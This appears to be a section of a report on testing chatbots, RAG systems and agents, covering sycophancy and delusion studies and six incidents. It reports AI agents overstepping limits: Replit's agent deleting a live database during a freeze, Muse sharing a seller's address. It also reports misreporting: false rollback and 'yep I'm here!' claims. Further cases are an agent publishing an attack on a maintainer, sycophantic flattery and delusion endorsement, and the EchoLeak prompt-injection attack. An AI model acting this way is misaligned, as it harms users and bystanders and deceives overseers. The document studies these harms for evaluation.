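Some of the most striking claims about biased agents come from role-playing experiments, not from giving a model tools. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) had models invent characters from different groups and then make choices as those characters, such as whether to leave home before a possible flood. GPT-4o showed significant bias in 1 of 12 tests when asked directly which group was more likely to make each choice, but the choices it made as the characters differed significantly between groups in 11 of 12. The much older GPT-3 showed the reverse pattern, with bias in all 12 direct tests and only 2 of the role-playing ones.

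Improvement on a text test didn't guarantee improvement in role-play. But in the flood experiment, the researchers asked the model to describe how likely each character was to evacuate before asking it to choose, so the descriptions could have introduced stereotypes. When the researchers left them out, GPT-4o's differences by gender and race in that experiment disappeared. Playing a stereotyped character is also different from rejecting a real applicant.

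The method is more relevant to personal agents, which make choices for someone they know a lot about. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to find 506 everyday decisions that differed by race, gender or political views, in areas including shopping, childcare and health. In 20 choices between formal and informal channels, such as booking through a website or texting someone, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 40% of the time, compared with 57% for White, Black and Asian characters.

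The researchers discarded scenarios that showed little difference and generated new ones, up to three times, so the 506 cases don't measure how common such differences are. They also tested characters rather than real customers. They worry that a travel agent could, for example, book a flight with two stops because of a stereotyped guess about what its user would pay. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't show an agent making worse purchases for real users from one group.

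*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks that require taking actions, including shopping and managing databases. It gave the agents 23 personas unrelated to the tasks, based on gender, origin, religion or profession, and performance fell by up to 26.2%. A developer could detect such a drop by measuring task completion with each persona. However, the study measured how well the agents worked, not whether they served some customers worse than others.

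Until somebody runs the direct test, developers will have to check their own agents' decisions for discrimination. They can change only the name on an application and send each version in a separate session, so that the model can't compare them directly. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the versions side by side, the models ranked identical candidates equally every time. Asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. If the product ranks several people at once, the developer should also shuffle the order, because being listed first helped a candidate about as much as the largest demographic effect in the study.

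## Experiments with long conversations

Most of the experiments with documents and tools gave the model a single message from the user. People often talk to a chatbot for much longer, and some harms build up only over a long conversation. The chatbot may come to agree with whatever its user believes, reinforce a delusion, encourage the user to depend on it, or handle a crisis worse at the two-hundredth message than at the first.

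DeepEval's conversation metrics don't measure any of these. For a general-purpose chatbot, its guide suggests Conversation Completeness and Turn Relevancy, which checks each reply against recent turns. A companion chatbot that spent weeks helping a user collect evidence that the neighbours were spying could score 1.0 on both and on the metrics for memory and role. The guide also shows how to write a custom metric for de-escalation, but its example is a customer whose order is late.

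### The case for testing whole conversations

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* that most safety tests miss harms that build up over a conversation because they score single responses. Each reply may look harmless while the repeated pattern does damage, and some behaviour appears only after several turns. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a typical case where the user first voices delusional ideas in turns 4 to 6, so a three-turn test would end too early. Ibrahim and colleagues add that existing multi-turn tests mostly imitated attackers, so developers learn little from them about ordinary users.

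The criticism that multi-turn tests focus on malicious users is based on reviews from 2023 and 2024. Since then, several groups have published multi-turn tests in which the user is mistaken, upset or delusional instead. The criticism still applies to some ready-made software, such as the multi-turn attacks in Microsoft's red-teaming tool.

Another of their objections is that a test can classify a reply as manipulative, but only a study of users can show whether the reply changed what anyone believed or did. This objection is less outdated, because the experiments below on sycophancy, delusions and crises all score the model's text.

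### Agreement under pressure

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with the model under test for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and the other half assumed a stereotype. The researchers counted a collapse when the model stated the false belief or stereotype as generally true, or when its first answer lacked the correct position.

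The table shows the percentage of questions on which each commercial model had collapsed.

| Model | False belief, by turn 5 | False belief, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.6 Terra would have had a perfect score on stereotypes in a five-turn test. Claude's figures are less certain because Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, although a human reviewer agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts.

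The percentages in these results are running totals, which can only rise, so the increase doesn't show that models weaken as a conversation goes on. After ten turns, Claude still held its position on 38 of the false beliefs, and it gave up eight of those positions (21%) in the next five turns. After 20 turns it still held 28 positions, and it gave up only two (7%) in the next five. It had probably already given up the positions that were easiest to shake. A longer test is still worth running, because it gives a model more chances to fail.

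The models often gave in to users even when they knew the right answer. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model. A test of factual knowledge would therefore be a poor guide to how a chatbot handles an insistent user.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used shorter and more realistic conversations. In each of 500 scenarios, a simulated user sends five messages and adapts them to the replies. For example, the user might want a complaint that accuses a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose, with no evidence that it was deliberate. Eight models from 2026 failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 scenarios about sycophancy. Ordinary users would probably see lower rates, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario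 and, where they could, kept one that a DeepSeek model had failed.

In *FIGS*, 94% of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited came after the first reply. Four of the five replies come after the first, so an even spread would give 80%. A test that scored only the first reply would still have missed nearly all of these failures.

Sycophancy was easy to reduce. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%. But on another 110 scenarios, which tested whether the model acknowledged what the user had shared, its failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed that the chatbot had become colder to distressed people. A third prompt, which asked for warmth as well as accuracy, cut sycophancy to 8.2% without making the model colder. The researchers tuned that prompt against their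 own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

### Delusions and crises

A chatbot's agreement could in principle lead even a sensible user into delusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs rationally over 100 exchanges but doesn't know that the chatbot is sycophantic. In 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of sycophancy, runaway false beliefs became more common as sycophancy increased. The model doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

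*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of early and late replies. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and isolated man who comes to believe the world is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. The team then sent five models the same 12 worrying messages, for example about stopping psychiatric medication. Each model received them with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116. Human raters scored the risk in each reply from 0 to 3.

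GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12 as the history grew. It denied being conscious when it had no history, but claimed to be an emergent mind when it had the full history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant instead did more to protect Lee as the history grew, for example by challenging his beliefs or directing him to help. A test without history would have understated both the danger of GPT-4o and the strengths of the other two models.

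The study used one invented conversation, and the researchers usually collected a single reply to each message. The raters didn't know which model they were scoring, but they knew how much history it had received.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts, most of about 20 messages, from real conversations of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They had each model write its own reply to every user message. In a separate analysis, when they added 350 earlier messages from the same conversations, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

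Moore and colleagues also checked whether the model was copying bad replies from earlier in the conversation. After they allowed for that, each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, by about four percentage points. They found no clear effect of conversation length on sycophancy.

In both studies, a model continues a conversation that another model helped write. A cautious model might never have let the conversation get that far. The studies are therefore better evidence of how a model behaves once a conversation has gone wrong than of how often its own conversations go wrong.

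Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, let the chatbots' replies shape the conversation. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half on the ChatGPT website and half through the API, the interface that software developers use. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. The difference was smaller for ChatGPT-5, which showed more harmful behaviour on the website. Researchers usually test through the API, so their results may not apply to the product that people use.

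On the website, the two versions suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. ChatGPT-4o did so most often at turn 4 and then less and less often, while ChatGPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. A metric that averaged over the whole conversation would have scored them about the same.

For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages over 30 days, from a user who slides from odd experiences into psychotic ideas. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to treat the problem as clinical on day 3, which the researchers considered premature. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never treated it as clinical. GPT-5.1 Instant did so consistently from day 21 but never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. Because the messages become more alarming over time, the study shows when models began to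 treat the problem as clinical, but can't show whether the same message would get a worse reply on day 30 than on day 1.

### Drift from the assistant character

One possible reason for late failures is that a model gradually stops behaving like an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures this in three open models. The researchers compared each model's internal activity when it answered as itself and when it played other characters, such as a hermit or a ghost. They used the difference to measure how assistant-like the model was at any moment.

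They then ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away when the user discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. In a separate test with role-play prompts, models further from the assistant end tended to give more harmful answers to the next question.

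A conversation's subject seems to matter more than its length. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A shop's support assistant is therefore probably at less risk than a companion chatbot, even if both hold long conversations. Under DeepEval's suggestions, both would start with the same completeness metric.

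### Emotional dependence

The evidence on dependence is the weakest. Moore and colleagues measured chatbot behaviour that might encourage it, such as declaring romantic feelings for the user. Rates of such behaviour ranged from 7.1% for GPT-5.4 mini to 53.4% for a version of Grok 4.20, and each extra 100 messages added about six percentage points. But these figures describe only the chatbot's replies. They don't show whether users became dependent, which could happen without affectionate messages and might not happen with them.

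Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring the effect on users directly. They point to a study that combined millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the people who had them. Few developers would have the resources for such a study, but once one study has linked a particular behaviour to harm, other developers can test for that behaviour in transcripts.

### RAG systems and agents

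None of these experiments was designed to test a RAG system or an agent. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that *FIGS* doesn't cover tool use or relationships that span many sessions. Moore and colleagues left out memory and retrieval, though deployed chatbots may have both.

RAG developers may already have a partial defence against sycophancy in the Faithfulness metric. If a doctor kept insisting on a higher dose and the doctors' system gave in, the metric could detect that the answer contradicted the guideline. But the system would have to retrieve the guideline again for that turn, and an answer with one false claim among ten would still pass.

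Agents have no such check, and they can act on a user's delusion as well as agree with it. In Nicholls and colleagues' experiment, when the user proposed cutting off his family to focus on his "mission", Grok 4.1 Fast advised him to block their texts and change his phone number. Grok could only give advice, but a personal agent with access to his phone might block the texts itself, and that would count as a success under Task Completion.

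Personal agents also know a lot about their users, which may affect how readily the agents agree with them. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalisation made models validate users' feelings more and hedge more, but on one set of open-ended questions it made them less likely to accept the user's framing. These results are too mixed to predict whether an agent with a long memory would be more sycophantic overall.

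### How far simulated users stand in for real ones

Many of these tests use a language model to play the user, and a simulated user can react quite differently from a real one. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took 1,777 real conversations in which an assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's opinion, and had a GPT-6 model write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The simulated user pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

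When challenged, the simulator pushed back 21% of the time if an LLM judge considered the assistant correct and 49% of the time if the judge considered it wrong. This is a problem for sycophancy tests, which need a user who keeps pressing when the assistant is right. Another GPT model and two Claude models reacted to challenges more like real people, though they pushed back too often overall. Developers should therefore check their simulator against real conversations before trusting its results.

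Tang and colleagues avoided the problem by forbidding their simulated user to concede and requiring a new argument every turn. But few real people would keep that up for 25 turns, so their collapse rates probably overstate what most users would see.

Without such instructions, simulated users are usually too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on a test of agents and found that the simulated users gave more positive feedback. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found that simulators struggled to reproduce the misunderstandings and other friction of real users, which could make a chatbot's results look too good. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that simulated users often have a fixed goal and can't decide to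 give it up. A test with such users can't show who would leave a harmful conversation.

Making a simulator sound more human doesn't solve this. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), giving simulators examples of real users' messages made the language of 11 out of 12 more realistic, but on each of three measures of how well they reproduced users' behaviour, only three out of ten improved.

People in crisis may be especially hard to simulate. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and finally in hospital, apparently chatting the whole time. ChatGPT-5 kept responding as if this were normal.

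Replaying real conversations avoids inventing users' behaviour, but the people in them can't react to the new replies. Developers who have suitable transcripts and permission to use them could replay them to check how their product answers messages late in a conversation. They could then use simulated users to test whether the product's own replies lead a conversation to the same point.

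## Incidents compared with the tests for their product type

Experiments are good at isolating causes, but most use invented requests and mock tools, while incidents involve real products and usually real victims. Each incident can be checked against the tests recommended for its product type to see how they would have scored the run, and whether a developer who used them would have had any warning.

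The table compares six incidents with the tests recommended for their product type. The last column applies DeepEval's and Microsoft's published advice, as it stood in 2026, to events that mostly happened earlier. The companies involved in the incidents may have used quite different tests, so a "pass" here is a judgement about the advice, not the company.

| Case | Product type | Main harm | Likely result on the recommended set |
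|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot gives wrong refund advice (2022) | Chatbot | False information | Pass |
| A ChatGPT update flatters its users (April 2025) | Chatbot | Damage to a user over a long conversation | Pass |
| An email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data (2025) | RAG system | Obedience to injected instructions | Pass |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database (July 2025) | Agent | Destructive action | Fail on Microsoft's set, uncertain on DeepEval's |
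| An agent publishes an attack on a volunteer (February 2026) | Agent | Harm to someone who is not a user | Probably pass |
| Meta's Muse sends a buyer to a seller's home (September 2026) | Agent | Disclosure of private data, harm to someone who is not a user | Depends on the rules the developer wrote |

### Air Canada's refund advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the support chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied six days after the conversation, and spent the winter trying to get the reduced fare.

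In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

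Conversation Completeness, DeepEval's starting metric for chatbots, would have given this conversation the maximum score of 1.0, because Moffatt wanted to know how to get the reduced fare and received a clear answer. Microsoft's four evaluators for harmful content would also have passed it, since the reply was polite and the subject harmless.

The chatbot's answer could have passed a faithfulness test despite the error. Suppose the developers had treated the chatbot as a RAG system and given the judge the linked page. The judge could reasonably have divided the advice into four claims: the airline offers bereavement fares, people who have already travelled can apply, they have 90 days, and they should use the refund form. If the page contradicted only the second claim, the error would have lowered faithfulness to 0.75, but the run would still have passed at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7. A test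 case that asked specifically about refunds after travel, with the right answer supplied, would have been much more useful.

The Air Canada chatbot case is a weaker example than its fame suggests, because nobody outside the airline knows what kind of program the chatbot was. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on the ruling, points out that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the chatbot gave scripted answers, an employee could have found the mistake by checking them against the policy page, without any metric.

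The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It based this finding on the contradiction between the chatbot and the web page, which Air Canada could not satisfactorily explain. The tribunal did not discuss in its ruling whether or how the airline had tested the chatbot.

### ChatGPT's flattery

OpenAI has been much more open about a failure of its own. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 May, describes the checks the update had gone through.

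OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the update, covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations concentrated on malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. A small number of real users tried the update and seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked to it, and some reported that it felt slightly off.

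None of the checks that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but that research was not yet part of the release process. The test results were good, and OpenAI released the update even though a few employees were uneasy. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

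The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it says can favour agreeable answers, and then judged the update in the trial partly on the same kind of ratings. A tendency to please people was therefore likely to improve the update's results, when OpenAI needed the trial to expose it.

DeepEval's starting metric for chatbots has a similar weakness, because it would count a user's intention as satisfied when they ask for approval of a rash decision and get it. Turn Relevancy would also be high, since flattery can be on topic. Microsoft's self-harm evaluator would catch the most serious replies but not encouragement to quit a job in anger.

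OpenAI lacked a sycophancy test, but it also overruled a warning from its own staff. A test with an agreed pass mark might have been harder to overrule than a tester's impression, but someone would still have had to act on a bad result for an update that users liked.

OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised evaluations for problems beyond sycophancy. The review gives no details of the new tests, so we can't tell whether they would have stopped the April update. Researchers have since built tests that could have given some warning, including tests from 2026 that use long arguments and simulated conversations.

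Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the missing evaluation with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement" and concludes that the company released the update prematurely. This criticism is fair, but it depends on what OpenAI admitted in its own review. Critics would have much less evidence to cite against a company that published no review.

The admission may also matter in court. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The allegations go well beyond one update that lasted a few days, but the review establishes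 that in spring 2025 OpenAI was studying emotional reliance without testing for it before each release. If the cases reach trial, evidence about what the company tested in other years could become public.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions from a company's own emails and files. In January 2025, the security firm Aim told Microsoft that an outsider could extract private data from it by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and Aim published the findings in June under the name EchoLeak.

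The attack was a form of indirect prompt injection. Copilot could read both confidential material and messages from strangers, and a stranger's message could influence what it did with the confidential material. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* attributes the weakness to design flaws typical of RAG assistants. Microsoft's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, calls it "AI command injection". The vulnerability's severity score was 9.3 out of 10.

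EchoLeak is a proven weakness with no known victims. The Hacker News found no sign that criminals had used it, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's assurance that no attacker had accessed sensitive user data.

The metrics that DeepEval suggests for RAG systems would not have detected the attack, because an ordinary test collection contains no hostile email. Even if the collection had included one, faithfulness could have stayed at 1.0, as it did for the salary file. Relevancy might have fallen if the stolen material had appeared in the answer, but a tester would have seen only that the answer was off topic.

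Microsoft's recommended combination of tests for RAG would have done little better, because its content check would not flag a confidential sales forecast and the combination omits the Indirect Attack test.

Microsoft may have tested Copilot with hundreds of injected instructions and still missed this attack. Aim's researchers said they had used a new technique, so a metric run on a fixed list of known attacks could well have missed it too. EchoLeak is therefore a better argument for continual red teaming, including by outsiders, than for adding another metric to the standard suite.

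The same product can also be assigned different types. Infosecurity Magazine treats Copilot as a RAG system, while Windows Central calls it an AI agent. Under Microsoft's restrictions, the label would determine whether a developer could use the Indirect Attack or Sensitive Data Leakage test, and a product like Copilot needs both.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit offers an agent that writes and runs software from a description in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying it out and posting about his progress. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

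The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He recovered the data himself.

Much of the coverage quoted the agent's apology, in which it said it panicked when a query returned nothing. The apology is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, since a language model can produce a plausible confession as easily as any other text. A post by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, is better evidence about the incident. He confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this "unacceptable".

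The recommended sets handle this case best. Lemkin's instruction was explicit, so Microsoft's Task Adherence evaluator should have failed the run. Google's check on the sequence of tool calls would also have failed it, unless the developer had listed the deletion among the expected calls.

DeepEval's metrics are less certain to catch the deletion. A Task Completion judge would probably give a low score if it identified the task as leaving the system alone, but might give a higher one if it inferred that the agent was supposed to repair something. Tool Correctness compares tool names, so it would miss the deletion if the agent used the same general tool for it as for ordinary work, as coding agents often do.

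Even with a good metric, a developer would have needed the right test case. Testing the agent on building small apps from scratch would never have shown it breaking a freeze. The test case would need a live database, an instruction to leave it alone, and some apparent reason to change it, and the developer would need to run it many times.

The false statement about the rollback is harder to catch. DeepEval and Microsoft recommend no metric for false information in agents, and a judge who reads only the transcript can't tell whether a backup exists. The surest test is to try restoring the data. NDTV reports that Masad said Replit had backups a user could restore with one click, so checking the agent's statement against the company's help pages might also have exposed the error. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* describes a similar problem in a consumer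 agent, which looked through someone's texts without consent and then gave a false account of what it was doing.

Replit responded mainly with controls. It began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These controls are more reliable than a metric, because an agent can't delete a database that it can't reach. Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem. In his public posts, he explained which protections the product lacked, but not which tests it had passed.

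### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library that programmers use to draw charts. In February 2026 he turned down a small code change from the account of an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping, then posted a link to it under the rejected change. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, recorded the exchange at the time. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

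Shambaugh had not chosen to use the agent and had no control over it. Its operator came forward anonymously some days later. In Shambaugh (2026), *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. They had set the agent up to find and fix bugs in scientific software, told it to blog often about its work, and mostly answered its questions in a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". Its personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down" and a rule against being obnoxious.

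The agent metrics that DeepEval suggests would probably have missed the harm. If the judge took the task to be getting the code accepted, Task Completion would be low, but it would have been just as low if the agent had replied graciously. If the task was to respond to the rejection and blog about it, Task Completion would be high because the agent did both. Tool Correctness would also be high because the agent used GitHub's command-line tool, as the operator had intended.

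To catch the attack on one programmer's motives, a safety metric would have needed a definition of harm that covered it and data that included what the agent published. The attack may fit none of Microsoft's four categories of harmful content. Google Cloud's safety metric covers harassment, but it doesn't check what an agent publishes through a tool. Microsoft's Task Adherence evaluator could have failed the run for breaking the file's rule against being obnoxious, though the rest of the file encouraged the agent to be combative.

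Which test was missing also depends on who was responsible. Shambaugh's personal estimate is a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it and a 5% chance that a person wrote the post while posing as an AI. He gives reasons for this estimate. In an earlier post, he used public records to show that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours into that stretch. However, the operator is anonymous, could have sent the agent a message at any point, and had good reason to play down their part. Willison also notes that prompting such an agent to behave this way is trivial.

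If the operator ordered the attack, the relevant test is red teaming, which checks whether the agent would refuse hostile requests. If nobody ordered it, the tester would instead need an ordinary case in which a stranger turns the agent down, and a metric for how the agent treats that stranger afterwards.

It is also unclear who should have run such a test. The agent used OpenClaw, a free program for running personal agents, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent did. Each supplier could have tested its own part thoroughly, but the finished product existed only on the operator's machine. Advice to developers about recommended sets of tests is unlikely to reach someone who regards the project as a "social experiment".

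### A keyboard sale in Toronto

A better-documented harm to a non-user came from a mass-market product. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of his keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of the messages. A buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was available, agreed a price and received Robb's address. Several hours later he arrived with his wife and daughter and messaged to say so. Muse answered "yep I'm here!", but Robb was not there and knew nothing about the sale.

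Usman gave up after 20 minutes, having believed throughout that he was talking to Robb. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the two men later made amends and that Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

Whether Muse exceeded its permissions is disputed. Robb says he entered his address as the pickup location but never agreed that Muse could give it to buyers, and that Muse accepted low offers without asking him. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his explanation that a standing setting for Marketplace messages had let Muse go ahead. When Meta began investigating, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) described it as unclear whether the agent had overstepped or had relied on permission it already had. Muse later wrote that it had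 never asked for consent, but this is no stronger evidence than the Replit agent's confession.

The dispute matters because most of the relevant metrics measure whether an agent followed its rules. Task Adherence should fail the run if Muse needed approval before sharing an address, but could pass it if Robb's setting allowed Muse to reply to buyers at its own discretion. Tool Correctness would pass the run either way, since a selling agent is supposed to send messages.

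The Task Completion score depends on when the record ends. A record ending when Muse and Usman agreed on a price and a time would make the task look nearly complete, while one continuing until the evening would show that no sale took place. Neither score would reflect that a family had waited outside a building because of a false message.

DeepEval's PII Leakage metric could flag the address if it were applied to outgoing messages, but it would also flag addresses that sellers willingly give to buyers. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need to record whether the seller had approved this meeting, which depends on the user's wishes rather than the text.

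The statement "yep I'm here!" would have been the easiest part to test. Muse had no basis for it, and a test case could have checked whether the agent claimed to know where its user was. Such a case would protect both the buyer and the seller. To write it, the developer would first have to consider the buyer, which none of the agent sets prompts them to do.

### What an incident can prove about testing

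In five of these six cases, the public doesn't know whether the developer had tested for the harm. The developer may have had no test for it, the test may have missed a rare failure, or somebody may have ignored a warning, as happened at OpenAI. Only the developer's own records can show which explanation is right, and of the six, only OpenAI has published a review that does so. A security advisory explains what was wrong with a product and a tribunal decides who should pay, but neither has to establish which tests the product had passed.

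Even OpenAI's review is a company's account of itself, written within days. Its admission that an evaluation was missing deserves a good deal of trust because it was embarrassing to make. The review is less conclusive on causes, and OpenAI calls its explanation of how the training changes combined an "early assessment".

The first reports of an incident can also misidentify the harm. BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), a Reuters story, describes internal posts by Meta employees about using Muse. One employee received two bank balances during a chat about fishing conditions. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that it was sending him another customer's details. A member of Meta's AI team replied that the agent appeared to be inventing such messages because of built-in prompts meant to keep users engaged between sessions.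 Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, treats the messages as confirmed hallucinations. The harm was therefore false information, not the disclosure of private data that the employee feared, and it needs a different metric.

Another complaint was more likely to involve real data. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she did not recall giving it access. A colleague found that his copy had permission by default to read Android notifications. Meta said that Android users must opt in to such access, and that employees use different versions of Muse from the public. A test of the public version might therefore have given a different result. Meta also said that employee testing exists to produce this kind of feedback. Outsiders learned about this feedback only because Reuters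 saw the posts.

Incidents are also a biased sample for judging tests, because they leave out the faults that developers found with a metric and fixed before release. The six cases can show that certain harms happen and that certain scores would not have registered them, but not what share of harms the recommended sets miss.

The six cases are also biased toward harms that people could identify and publicize. Lemkin, Shambaugh and Robb all had an audience and the technical knowledge to work out what had happened, and Moffatt kept a screenshot. People who suffer discriminatory treatment can rarely work out what happened, because they can't see how the product treated anyone else. That none of the six cases involves discrimination is therefore no reason to think it is rare, and developers should not use news coverage to decide which harms to test for.

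### Counting incidents by product type

A larger count might overcome some of these limits. If a database recorded the product type and harm for every incident, a researcher could compare the most common harms in agents or RAG systems with the recommended sets. Several organisations collect AI incidents, but their entries for two of these cases suggest that such a count would be unreliable.

The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) has fields for the industry, the type of harm, the people affected and the AI system's task. The harm fields sensibly list damage to property and reputation, but the task field lists "Content generation" and "Interaction support/chatbots". A researcher who sorted incidents by task would count this well-known case of an agent deleting a database as a chatbot problem, and might conclude that chatbots should be tested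 for deleting databases.

The entry's summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, is also unreliable. It refers to permanent data loss, but Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered his data. Anyone using such entries to rank harms by severity would rank this one too high.

The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's post and links it to an incident with six reports. Grouping reports by incident helps prevent a much-discussed case from being counted six times. The incident's title calls MJ Rathbun an "AI Coding Agent" and includes the word "Allegedly", a reasonable precaution when the operator's role is uncertain. The report page has no field for product type, so a researcher would have to take it from the title or read the reports.

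Titles are an unreliable guide to product type because journalists and companies use words like "agent" loosely, as the coverage of Copilot shows. Security records avoid this by naming the product. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, the entry for EchoLeak, lists the affected product as Microsoft 365 Copilot and the vendor as Microsoft, but the researcher still has to decide what type of product Copilot is.

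Two entries are too few to judge either database as a whole, and the AI Incident Database has separate classifications that may record more. But the two entries do show that researchers should reread the cases before counting them by the existing labels. Databases would be more useful if they recorded which data a product could read, which tools it could use, and whether it needed approval to act. Those facts would classify Copilot, Replit's agent and Muse more accurately than any of the three type names.

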